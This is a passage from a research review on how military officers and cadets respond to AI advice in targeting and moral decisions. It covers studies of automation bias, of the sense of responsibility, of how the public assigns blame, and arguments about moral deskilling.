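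But the figure of 44 per cent is probably much too high. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds in total, and an algorithm advised them in about four ninths of these, or roughly 520. The reported percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to cover nearly every round with AI advice, including those in which the cadet and the algorithm already agreed. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, saw that the algorithm agreed and kept her answer would apparently count as having rejected correct advice.

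A better measure would count only rounds in which the person was wrong at first and the algorithm was right. Even then, as Kahn and colleagues accept, someone might keep a wrong answer out of confidence in her own eyesight rather than distrust of machines. That confidence could be reasonable. Rejecting good advice is a fault when the officer has evidence that the system is more reliable than she is on this kind of question, and no particular reason to think this case is an exception.

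The cadets' opinions give some reason to watch for this error. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while in the public group far more people agreed than disagreed. But the cadets were more positive than the public group about AI's benefits and more likely to find it exciting. Their doubts about its accuracy could protect them from an unreliable system, but could also keep them from making good use of a reliable one.

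### Advice that people cannot or do not check

In the easier rounds at West Point, the evidence was on the screen. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* that people resist wrong advice much less well when they have to rely on memory. In their simulated drone task, each of 135 participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot gave its own answer, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

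The robot told participants that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. It was programmed to contradict them at random in half the rounds, regardless of what they had seen. When it did, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications and 61.9 per cent of their decisions about whether to kill. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent in their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot contradicted them. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that looked more or less human, participants again reversed their answers in most cases when contradicted.

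The participants had some excuse for deferring to the robot. They rated their confidence in their first answers at 55 out of 100 on average, and those who deferred had been less confident than those who did not. It is reasonable to defer to a reliable partner when one's own memory is weak, but the participants made the mistake of assuming that the robot was reliable when they had no record of its performance. Those who thought it more intelligent deferred more often. An officer can ask for a system's performance record, although she may not get it.

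Participants who switched to the robot's answer rated their confidence in it at about 48 out of 100, no higher than for their original answer. They acted on the robot's answer without having persuaded themselves that it was right. Those who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies, so the robot's advice was more likely to stop an attack than to start one. This reluctance to kill is encouraging, though the participants knew that nobody was in danger.

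Holbrook and colleagues did not set out to model how armed forces identify targets, so their results don't show that officers would reverse 58 per cent of their decisions. Those results differ so much from the ones at West Point that the task probably matters a great deal. The West Point study also had harder rounds, with one of the three identifying features completely hidden, but the main analysis excluded them because nobody could tell good advice from bad. An officer reviewing a recommended target may also be unable to tell whether the advice is good.

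People who can check an answer may not do so. In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people questions that invite a quick wrong answer but that most adults could work out. A well-known question of this type asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

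People consulted the chatbot on more than half the questions. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt a machine's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a defined task to a tool such as a calculator while continuing to direct the reasoning. People who trusted AI more or enjoyed hard thinking less surrendered more.

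The second experiment added a time limit, which Shaw and Nave expected to increase people's reliance on the chatbot. Under the limit, the chatbot's right answers made up for some of the accuracy people lost through haste, while its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. An officer with a deadline therefore has the most to gain from a system that is right, so it is harder to tell her simply to ignore it. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they had been right. This weakened the effect of wrong answers somewhat but did not remove it, and officers who approve strikes seldom get feedback that quickly.

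The gains and losses in the first experiment also show why an average can mislead a commander. If those gains and losses stayed the same at other error rates, people would do slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none, since a gain of 25 points outweighs a loss of 15. A force that measured only overall accuracy would call the tool a success and miss that it had led people into mistakes they would have avoided alone. That may be acceptable in a quiz or a leave roster, but helping to find two other targets does not make a wrong strike acceptable.

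Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. In the drone task, participants became more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was random. An officer who has to account for a decision may honestly tell an inquiry that she was sure of the target, but if her certainty came from the machine, it is not evidence that she checked.

AI advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026) reports this effect even when participants were rewarded for accuracy and the advice was wrong. The West Point task didn't allow that answer, since participants had to classify every aircraft as friendly or hostile. A real officer can often wait, ask for another source or refuse to decide, and a study that leaves out those options misses some of the best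 responses to doubtful advice.

### Approval without trust

Cadets and civilian volunteers can show how people respond to advice, but they have never held a command. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges who had held one. Most were majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents, and many had served in combat and made decisions about drones.

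*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the first of two experiments. Officers read about a technology that helped with either battlefield fighting or strategy and was supervised by either humans or machines. A baseline group read a version that specified neither the use nor the supervisor. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and support for it from one to five. Trust was lowest, at 18.8 per cent below the baseline, when the technology helped with strategy and machines supervised it. When humans supervised the strategic technology, trust was 10.5 per cent below the baseline.

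For battlefield systems under machine supervision, the officers' support was significantly higher than their trust. Lushenko calls this gap a serious problem and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept kinds of warfare that conflict with their own preferences. But the survey did not measure whether they felt obliged, and there are less troubling explanations. An officer might want her country to develop a weapon because an enemy has one, while doubting that it works well enough to use today. She might also support a system she distrusts as long as someone limits where it operates.

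The gap becomes a fault if an officer signs for the system's results while privately believing that it is unreliable. She would then fail Filler's test of being able to explain when it is reliable. An officer who distrusts a system and reports her doubts serves the public better than one who trusts it without good reason. Lushenko's ratings do not show how many of the officers would report their doubts.

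Lushenko's second experiment, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), examined what raises and lowers officers' trust. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology used in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation, and the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings. The officers were a convenience sample and do not represent the US armed forces as a whole.

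On a scale from zero to one, officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when humans and machines shared control, and was lower when the machine was fully autonomous (0.59) or humans operated the system manually. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most deaths. Both international and American regulation raised trust compared with no regulation. These results do not fit the view that officers defer to machines without thinking.

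One officer wanted "above 95 percent accuracy" before trusting a system to strike without a human to hold accountable. If that officer meant the kind of figure a supplier quotes, the standard is less strict than it sounds, because when real targets are rare, most of the targets such a system flags can be false. Even a careful officer may not ask the right question about an error rate.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. Lushenko defines trust as a willingness to use a technology in the belief that it will perform reliably, and separates this from any view about whether its use is legitimate. But a system that kills a thousand civilians to save two soldiers might be performing as its designers intended, so officers who gave such systems low trust ratings may have been partly expressing disapproval. If so, trust and support are less distinct than the first experiment suggests. The scenarios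 also describe Army forces using a new military technology, so they provide less evidence about advice to senior leaders than the article's title implies.

Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI tended to trust it more, although the evidence for this link is weak. Lushenko interprets this link as deference to political authority, and adds that such approval may help shield commanders from blame when accidents happen. Public servants should want elected representatives to authorise the tools they use, but not as a way to avoid answering for how they use them. Researchers cannot tell from a trust rating which motive an officer has.

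Studies of other groups have had similar results. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and Sparrow, tests the common assumption that young people entering the forces will trust AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found some trust in AI in theory, but conservative views about how it should be used and supervised. Lushenko also cites a 2025 study by Marina Miron and others of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, whose attitudes depended on largely the same considerations as those of the Americans. Belgian experiments in which military cadets played drone operators come closer to observing conduct, but they concern moral choice and the feeling of responsibility, not trust in AI advice.

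None of these surveys gave officers a mixture of right and wrong advice and recorded how they responded. An officer may sincerely say that she would never let a machine make a final decision, then approve its recommendations one after another during a long night. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

### From ten rounds to a command post

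In the West Point and drone experiments, about half of the machine's advice was wrong. Many systems in service will be wrong less often, which may make their errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A cadet who does well over ten rounds might do worse after accepting 300 correct recommendations in a row. The artillery targeter who came to accept one target after another had reached that stage, which a twelve-minute experiment cannot reproduce.

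The experiments also measured only what people did with advice they received. They did not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, which is the other main form of automation bias. In the worked example of 10,000 objects, the classifier missed five military vehicles. An officer who looks only where the software has flagged something will miss them too, without having received any advice to accept or reject.

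In war, an officer also makes decisions as a member of a staff, whereas the experiments tested people one at a time, with no superior waiting for a result and no colleague to consult. An officer can find it harder to overrule a system that a general has publicly praised, and easier if a sergeant is sceptical of it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders might instruct officers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who then followed bad advice would be obeying her organisation, so testing her for personal bias would not reveal the cause. They suggest studying teams, non-commissioned officers, and mid- and late-career officers.

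Military exercises could supply some of the missing evidence, because the organisers know what every target is. They could have serving officers use a system for several days, insert occasional errors into its recommendations without warning, and count separately how often each team accepts a wrong recommendation, rejects a right one or overlooks a target that the system missed. Comparing tired teams with rested ones, and a two-minute deadline with a ten-minute one, would show a commander how much time her staff needs to judge a recommendation properly before approving it. An exercise would test officers on the work they actually do, although they would know that nobody would die as a result of their decisions.

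## Experiments on moral choice and the feeling of responsibility

Kuennen calls officers' feeling that their decisions are their own subjective responsibility, and he expects officers who lack it to notice less and care less about what they do. An exercise that counted wrong approvals would not measure this feeling. Psychologists have tested what weakens it and whether AI advice changes people's choices about killing. Several of the experiments come from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, which trains Belgium's officers.

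### Measuring the sense of agency

The *sense of agency* is the experience of being the author of one's actions and their effects. Self-reports of it are unreliable, because people like to take credit for good results and cadets know that an officer is supposed to feel responsible. For such reasons, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, prefer an indirect measure, though they also ask for ratings.

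A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay in milliseconds. People judge the delay to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain moves their finger. Psychologists call this effect *intentional binding* and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The differences are small. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) builds on an earlier experiment in which civilians estimated the delay at 367 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 426 when they obeyed an order.

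Machines can have a similar effect to orders. Salatino and colleagues cite a 2012 flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and others, in which people's sense of agency fell as automation did more of the flying.

Like Kuennen's subjective responsibility, the sense of agency can be weak in someone who is responsible and strong in someone who deserves no blame. The interval method also requires the effect to follow the action within a second. A colonel who approves a strike may wait half an hour for the result, and someone else fires the weapon. Her estimate of the delay between a key press and a tone would be weak evidence of whether she will accept responsibility for the decision at an inquiry.

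### Orders, rank and training

Caspar and colleagues tested men in pairs. One man could earn five cents by pressing a key that gave the other a painful electric shock, or he could press a second key that gave no shock and no money. He chose freely for 60 rounds, and for another 60 an experimenter stood beside him and told him which key to press. A tone followed every press, and he estimated the delay between the two. The men then swapped roles, so both knew what the shocks felt like.

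The first study compared 38 cadets at the start of their training with 39 civilian students. The second compared 28 other junior cadets with 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets had trained for about five years and become lieutenants, and the privates had served for about as long. Caspar and colleagues also recorded how strongly each man's brain responded to the tone, as a sign of how fully he registered the results of his actions.

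| Group | Estimated delay | Brain's response to the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | Shorter in free choice than under orders | Weaker under orders |
| Junior cadets | No reliable difference | Weaker under orders |
| Privates | No reliable difference | Weak in both conditions |
| Senior cadets | Shorter in free choice than under orders | Strong in both conditions |

In the first study, it made no difference whether the orders came from an army captain in uniform or a civilian scientist.

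Caspar and colleagues conclude that working in a strict hierarchy makes free choices feel more like obedience, and that officer training can reverse this by teaching people to take responsibility for their own actions and for those they command. If so, a military could train officers to feel the responsibility that Kuennen wants them to feel.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Nobody followed the same men through their training, and the senior cadets had master's degrees while the privates needed only an elementary school certificate. When participants chose freely, the senior cadets differed reliably from the privates but not from the junior cadets. Caspar and colleagues did check whether the academy simply keeps people who start with a strong sense of agency, but the junior cadets who later left had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

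Another difficulty is that the method of calculation removes any general difference between the groups. People use a scale of milliseconds differently, so Caspar and colleagues sensibly expressed each man's estimates relative to his own average. The results can show that free choice and orders felt much the same to junior cadets, but they are less able to show why. The cadets' free choices may have felt like obedience, as Caspar and colleagues believe, or their obedience may have felt like free choice. An armed force would worry about the first possibility, but might welcome the second in someone who will have to answer for carrying out orders.

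Caspar and colleagues could not test whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse a bad order, because hardly anyone in their experiments disobeyed. A later brain-imaging study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, compared officer cadets and civilians who disobeyed. The cadets had a weaker sense of agency than the civilians, even when they disobeyed for someone else's benefit. So cadets can do the right thing against orders without feeling, by this measure, that the act is fully theirs.

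### Cadets as drone operators beside an AI

Salatino and colleagues studied what happens when a machine gives advice rather than orders. They first tried out a task on 31 Belgian cadets, who watched a simulated radar display. Each pale square stood for ten allied soldiers, and a white square stood for an enemy. If a cadet left an enemy alone, five allies would die. If he attacked, he might kill allies near the target. The system either gave no help, gave information about the risk, or recommended a decision.

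*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment. Cadets again played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. One of the three kinds of trial posed a moral conflict. The cadets completed one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

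In the morally difficult trials, the cadets' decisions depended partly on the AI's input. Their sense of agency, measured by the interval method, was stronger in these trials than in the others. But they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI than when they decided alone.

The two measures of feeling are consistent, because one changed with the difficulty of the trial and the other with the presence of the AI. For the same reason, a force cannot use one as a substitute for the other. Reported responsibility fell even when the cadets worked with the conservative AI. If they had only wanted someone to share the blame for killing, an adviser that urged restraint should have given them less reason to feel relieved of it. Perhaps people feel less responsible whenever a second party has had a say, whatever it recommends. If so, a human adviser would have the same effect,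 but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

### Four seconds to decide

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 36 cadets and officers, who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. In "attack" trials, there were enemies and no risk to civilians or infrastructure. In "no-attack" trials, there were no enemies, or the risk outweighed the military gain. In "moral" trials, an attack would kill enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might lead to allied deaths. After each decision, participants saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from -100 to 100.

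Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the attack trials, 2 per cent of the no-attack trials and 60 per cent of the moral trials. Their average responsibility rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. The average was 73.3 when they had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had four. In the moral trials, the shorter time lowered it from 73.8 to 70.3.

These drops are statistically reliable but small, at most about six points on a 200-point scale. People who rate their responsibility at 69 still feel largely responsible. Participants gave their ratings after seeing whether the decision had turned out well or badly, so the ratings may partly reflect luck.

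Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and therefore decide differently. They report that the type of trial affected how often people attacked, but report no such effect of the AI or time pressure. They still take the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that it leads to overreliance. This does not follow, since a person can feel less responsible just because she had no time to think.

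The share of attacks is a poor measure of reliance on the AI. If the AI recommends attacking in half of the moral trials and holding back in the other half, people could follow it every time and still attack about as often as before. To detect reliance, researchers would need to compare each decision with the advice that came before it.

### Moral advice after three months together

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 62 American cadets had three months to get to know their adviser, compared with a few minutes in most laboratory studies. Kuennen is the philosopher who wrote the essay on responsible commanders that began this discussion. As part of a military strategy course, 41 cadets worked with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human in a realistic command-and-control simulation. Both kinds of adviser gathered intelligence, checked targets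 and analysed threats.

The cadets then answered a question about an imaginary war by choosing one of five options on a scale. At one end, all the soldiers die and all the civilians live, with about six million deaths in total. At the other end, all the civilians die and all the soldiers live, with about four million deaths. The three middle options split the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Each cadet first answered without advice. The adviser then gave written advice to minimise total deaths, and the cadet answered again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, and the cadet gave a third answer.

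After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, nearly all of them towards the advice. The median answer moved from the second option to the third. Almost the same share changed with the robot adviser (49 per cent) as with the human one (48 per cent), but with groups this small, the true difference could be as much as 25 percentage points either way.

The change did not last after the second recommendation. Of the 30 cadets who had moved, 28 moved again and 16 ended exactly where they had started. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change, but nearly all of them must have ended up more protective of civilians than at the start, because only one of all 62 cadets finished closer to the first recommendation than he or she began. The second recommendation favored that direction, so there is very little sign that the first had a lasting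 effect.

The study also does not show how long any change would last without contrary advice, because all three answers came in one task at the end of the course. It had no group that answered three times without advice, and some people may revise an answer merely because they are asked again. It also had no group that had just met the robot, so the effect of the three months is unknown. One cadet with a human adviser wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was" (the study's name for the adviser), which suggests that three months did not always produce much of a bond.

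The cadets' written explanations are more encouraging. No more than 8 per cent at either stage said, in effect, that they were following the adviser's orders. Most gave reasons about the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the risks that soldiers accept when they enlist. Some rejected the robot as a moral authority, and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". But cadets who gave their reasons after reading a recommendation may have taken those reasons from it. An officer who adopts an adviser's argument along with its conclusion will probably feel, perhaps rightly, that she has thought for herself.

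It is harder to decide whether the cadets who followed the first advice chose badly. The option with the fewest deaths also sacrifices every civilian, contrary to what armies teach about protecting them. One cadet stopped short of that option because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". No real officer chooses from a list of options involving millions of deaths, and the scenario does not explain how the civilians would die. The study is better evidence that advice can change a considered moral judgement than that it makes the judgement worse.

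Wolff, in a University of Regensburg dissertation, also found that moral advice had about the same influence whether it came from an AI or a human. But in Wolff's nine dilemmas, advice to sacrifice some people for the greater good had little effect, while advice against it reliably had an effect. The scale may explain the difference, because an American cadet could move one step towards fewer deaths without fully accepting the recommendation. That is harder when the choice is between killing and not killing.

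### Labels on a gunner's screen

An Australian experiment found no significant effect of AI on decisions to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested software that detects objects in video and labels them on the screen. Armies hope that such labels will prevent mistakes, while critics fear that people will trust them too much, but both assume that people act on the labels.

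Trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner who uses a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each short film, a stranger appeared and took out either a weapon or a harmless object, which was a camera in one series and a phone in the other. The screen showed a correct label, an incorrect label or none. The trainees could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. The labels made no difference for the first 54 trainees, who saw clear footage. The researchers then blurred and darkened the films and tested another 27.

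| Label on the screen | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, poor footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

Relying on their own eyes did not always help the trainees. Many mistook the camera, which had an unusual shape, for a weapon. In the researchers' model, for clear footage of a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if the person held a rifle and 32 per cent if he held the camera. About two thirds of the trainees would therefore have shot a man with a camera. In poor footage, the chance of a correct decision about the man with the camera fell to 20 per cent. Correct labels did not reliably prevent these errors, and the trainees were usually confident that they had decided well even when they had not.

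Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also write that participants tended to hesitate before pulling the trigger, citing 96 per cent correct decisions for withholding fire and 69 per cent for shooting in the clear footage. These figures fit badly with the camera results if they describe what people did when they should have held fire. They make more sense as the percentages of decisions to hold fire and decisions to shoot that were correct. On that reading, the trainees were too quick to shoot, and nearly a third of their shots hit somebody with a camera or a phone.

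The experiment therefore gives little support for such labels, because even a correct label does not help a person who ignores it. It also does not prove that labels have no effect, since with 27 people in the poor-footage condition it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The word "ethical" in the title also overstates what the task tested. The researchers counted a shot as correct whenever the person held a weapon, though they had told the trainees that civilians in the area carried weapons too. The experiment mostly tested whether people could recognise an object, which may be why its result differs from the Belgian and American ones. A gunner who thinks he can see a rifle has his own evidence against a label, much as the West Point cadets could check an aircraft's wings. In a moral dilemma, looking more closely at the screen won't settle how many civilians a target is worth,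 so advice can influence the choice more.

### Whether feeling less responsible causes worse decisions

In both Belgian experiments of 2025, people reported feeling less responsible when an AI advised them. The two studies are not fully independent, because they come from largely the same researchers at the same academy. None of these experiments has shown that people who feel less responsible then decide carelessly.

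To show that a weaker feeling of responsibility leads to worse decisions, researchers would have to weaken the feeling without changing the advice, the evidence or the deadline, and then count the bad decisions. In the experiment with the aggressive and conservative AIs, Salatino and colleagues found changes in both decisions and reported responsibility. But the AI's input could have changed the decisions directly, by drawing attention to the enemies or to the risk, even if the cadets had felt fully responsible throughout. In the experiment on time pressure, responsibility ratings fell, but the researchers reported no corresponding change in attacks. Tossell and colleagues and the Australian team measured choices, but not how responsible people felt as they made them.

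*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports a civilian experiment in which people divided money between themselves and a recipient, and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave the recipient significantly less, and people who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Perhaps they used the AI because it let them be selfish with an easier conscience, but they may equally have decided to be selfish first and told the researchers afterwards that the AI was responsible. Keeping a little extra money is also very different from approving a strike.

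Judging whether decisions got worse also requires a standard. In the Belgian moral trials, reasonable officers could disagree about whether to attack, so a change in the number of attacks does not by itself show that decisions got worse. Researchers could set a clearer standard by including cases in which the law plainly forbids the attack but the AI recommends it.

Officers may also be right to feel less responsible in some cases. An officer with four seconds to decide has less control than one with 15, and if control is a condition of responsibility, it would be odd if she felt no difference. A force that raised every officer's responsibility rating to 100 might cause more of the moral injury that Devitt warns about without preventing any wrong strikes. A commander should worry instead about a loss of felt responsibility that the officer's situation doesn't justify, as when a lieutenant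 has ample time and good evidence but feels that the decision is no longer his because a recommendation has appeared on the screen.

It is still plausible that such a lieutenant will check less. Kuennen's argument about noticing and caring gives a reason to expect this, and the financial experiment is consistent with it. An armed force can reasonably act on that suspicion when it designs a workstation or a course, as long as it does not assume that restoring the feeling of responsibility will also restore the judgement.

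### Whom the public blames

Officers also answer to people who were not present when they made their decisions. Sparrow assumed that most people would balk at holding a machine morally responsible for a death. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested this assumption with a version of his example. They analysed answers from 307 people recruited online in the United States, Japan and Germany.

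Participants read a story in which a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. For about half of the participants, the pilot was an experienced human called Woods. For the others, it was EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants rated how wrong the act was, and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths, on scales from one to seven.

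People thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held Woods, the human pilot, more morally responsible than the AI, but the AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. In all three countries, people held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent Woods, but they blamed him less for the AI's crime than they blamed Woods for his own. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, the result was much the same whether the pilot was human or AI.

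When an AI commits a crime, people look for someone to blame rather than concluding that nobody is responsible. They put part of the blame on the machine, which hardly any philosopher in this debate would do.

The questions may have partly shaped the result. People asked to rate how responsible EMEX2 is may assume that the question makes sense, and may mean little more than that the aircraft caused the deaths. Kneer and Christen tried to prevent this by asking separately about causing the deaths, and people answered the two questions differently. Kneer and Christen also cite earlier studies in which people blamed robots when asked in other ways.

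The findings suggest that a general who sends an autonomous aircraft should expect the public to hold him more responsible for its crimes than for a human pilot's, which fits the view that commanders must answer for the tools they choose. But the public is also willing to put some of the blame on the machine, which could help a general who wants to escape it. Danaher, who first described the mismatch between people's wish to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it, warned that manufacturers and users could exploit this willingness. An honest officer would have to correct the public when it blames the software, even though doing so would increase her own share of the blame.

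## Studies of whether judgement weakens when AI does the work

The West Point cadets spent about twelve minutes with their algorithm, but an officer may work with such systems for most of a career. She might get better at judging their advice, or lose the ability to judge without it. Several philosophers and soldiers expect her moral judgement to decline. The most direct measurements of such a decline come from medicine, where researchers have tested doctors before and after they used AI to look for growths in the bowel.

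### Vallor's argument

When Biggar defended drone pilots, he was answering Vallor's fear of *moral deskilling*, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, borrowed the word "deskilling" from sociologists, who had used it of machinists whose knowledge lost its value when factories bought automated tools. Her argument has three premises:

1. People acquire moral skill by making moral decisions repeatedly, learning from their mistakes and taking correction from people who already have the skill.
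2. When machines make these decisions, officers get fewer chances to practise.
3. A supervisor who lacks the skill cannot judge well when to overrule the machine.

If all three are true, automation can leave officers unable to supervise the systems they rely on. Automation can also stop them from becoming courageous, honourable or compassionate in their work, since moral skill is necessary for virtue.

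Vallor's clearest example is software that defends government networks and needs a supervisor's approval before it counter-attacks. She assumes for the sake of argument that it reliably picks a proportionate response. The supervisor still has to recognise an exception, and she asks how he could have learned to in a profession where people no longer regularly make such decisions. He could study the ethics of war, but she thinks reading does not produce skill without practice.

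Whether the second premise is true depends on how a force uses its software. An officer who studies the video and argues with her legal adviser before approving a strike is getting practice. Vallor thinks supervisors will get much less practice if they have only a fraction of a second to veto, or if they oversee dozens or hundreds of drones at once. But she accepts that computers have relieved many office workers of filing and copying and given them harder work, so whether a particular technology deskills people is an empirical question.

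In reply to the objection that soldiers have always made hurried decisions, Vallor argues that people need a good deal of moral knowledge to make even these tolerably well, and that disaster becomes much more likely if nobody in the chain of command has it. She also concedes that armies can deskill officers without any machines, by giving them legal templates and decision trees to follow. To measure the effect of AI, researchers therefore have to compare it with how officers worked before, which may already have required little judgement.

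### Habits of deference

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the argument to decision-support systems. If people form their character by practice, as Aristotle held, then an officer also forms hers when she repeatedly defers to a machine. If the machine's answers were better than hers, deferring would improve her decisions now but could still leave her less able to make them herself.

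They connect this with *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will. The term fits an officer who wants to go to bed and so accepts a recommendation she knows she should examine, but not an officer who accepts it because she has good evidence that the system is usually right on this kind of question. Ringquist and Thompson partly allow for this when they say that people who routinely ignore useful tools may lack prudence.

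Their argument leaves open how much the loss matters. Suppose a system halves the number of wrong strikes but makes officers worse at judging targets unaided. Most people living near the targets would presumably accept that trade. The loss would still matter in practice, because an enemy may jam the system or the system may handle some cases badly, and Ringquist and Thompson point out that commanders will sometimes have to plan without AI. Vallor adds that moral skill is valuable in itself, as a craftsman's skill is, so its loss would be regrettable even if machines did the work equally well. That may be true, but the value of the skill in itself is a weak reason to accept more deaths.

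Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (November 2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that AI erodes a commander's intuition. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called this intuition *coup d'œil*, the ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. He thought it partly innate, but also developed through education, experience and repeated judgement under uncertainty. According to the paper, commanders get used to deferring to AI, many of them rely on similar models and so overlook the same things, and the systems' designers settle political and ethical questions that the commanders never see.

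The claim about similar models adds to Vallor's argument because it describes a weakness that can arise even if no officer loses personal skill. When ten commanders each misjudge an enemy in their own way, some will probably notice a deception that the others miss, but one deception may fool them all if they rely on the same model. Tests of individual officers would not reveal this weakness.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are less convincing about how much people defer. They cite research indicating that people in high-stakes operational settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. The drone task described by Holbrook and colleagues produced a similar figure, but the West Point cadets adopted the algorithm's wrong answers only about 8 per cent of the time when they could check the evidence. Deference varies too much between tasks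 for a single range to describe it. How much intuition officers have to lose is also uncertain, because many reach high command with little experience of large-scale war.

### Hovd's institutional account

Hovd (2023), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks in *Tools of war and virtue* that Vallor looks for the danger in the wrong place. He quotes her later claim that soldiers can acquire military virtues only in war, not in a classroom or simulator. If that were true, he argues, military courage would have little to do with ordinary courage, and civilians would have no standards of their own for judging their armed forces. Congress would be as badly placed to oversee the military as Vallor's untrained supervisor is to oversee a machine. Most modern soldiers also see too little combat to form a habit from it, so they must bring much of their virtue with them.

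Hovd illustrates this with Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. In 1968 Thompson came upon American soldiers massacring villagers at My Lai in Vietnam and landed his helicopter between the soldiers and fleeing civilians. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a family that valued integrity and opposed racism, and to his years in the Boy Scouts and the Episcopal Church. If these formed his character, someone like him could presumably supervise autonomous weapons well without having fought.

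The example supports a modest version of Hovd's view. Upbringing may explain why Thompson cared about the villagers, but many of the soldiers on the ground presumably also grew up with families and churches. Hovd also attributes a stronger claim to Vallor than her 2013 argument requires, which is only that a supervisor has practised decisions "of the very same or a similar kind". A decent person with no experience of targeting may want to protect civilians and still not notice that a lorry outside a clinic is delivering medicine. Learning to notice this takes practice, though not necessarily in war.

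In Hovd's own account of deskilling, a new technology can change what an armed force does so much that its officers' existing judgement no longer fits. He regards a professional's virtue as partly constituted by the institution, because an officer reasons and acts through its orders, roles, reports and equipment. He compares officers with athletes such as basketball players who relied on the dunk. When American college basketball banned it from 1967 to 1976, such a player became less effective although his body had not changed.

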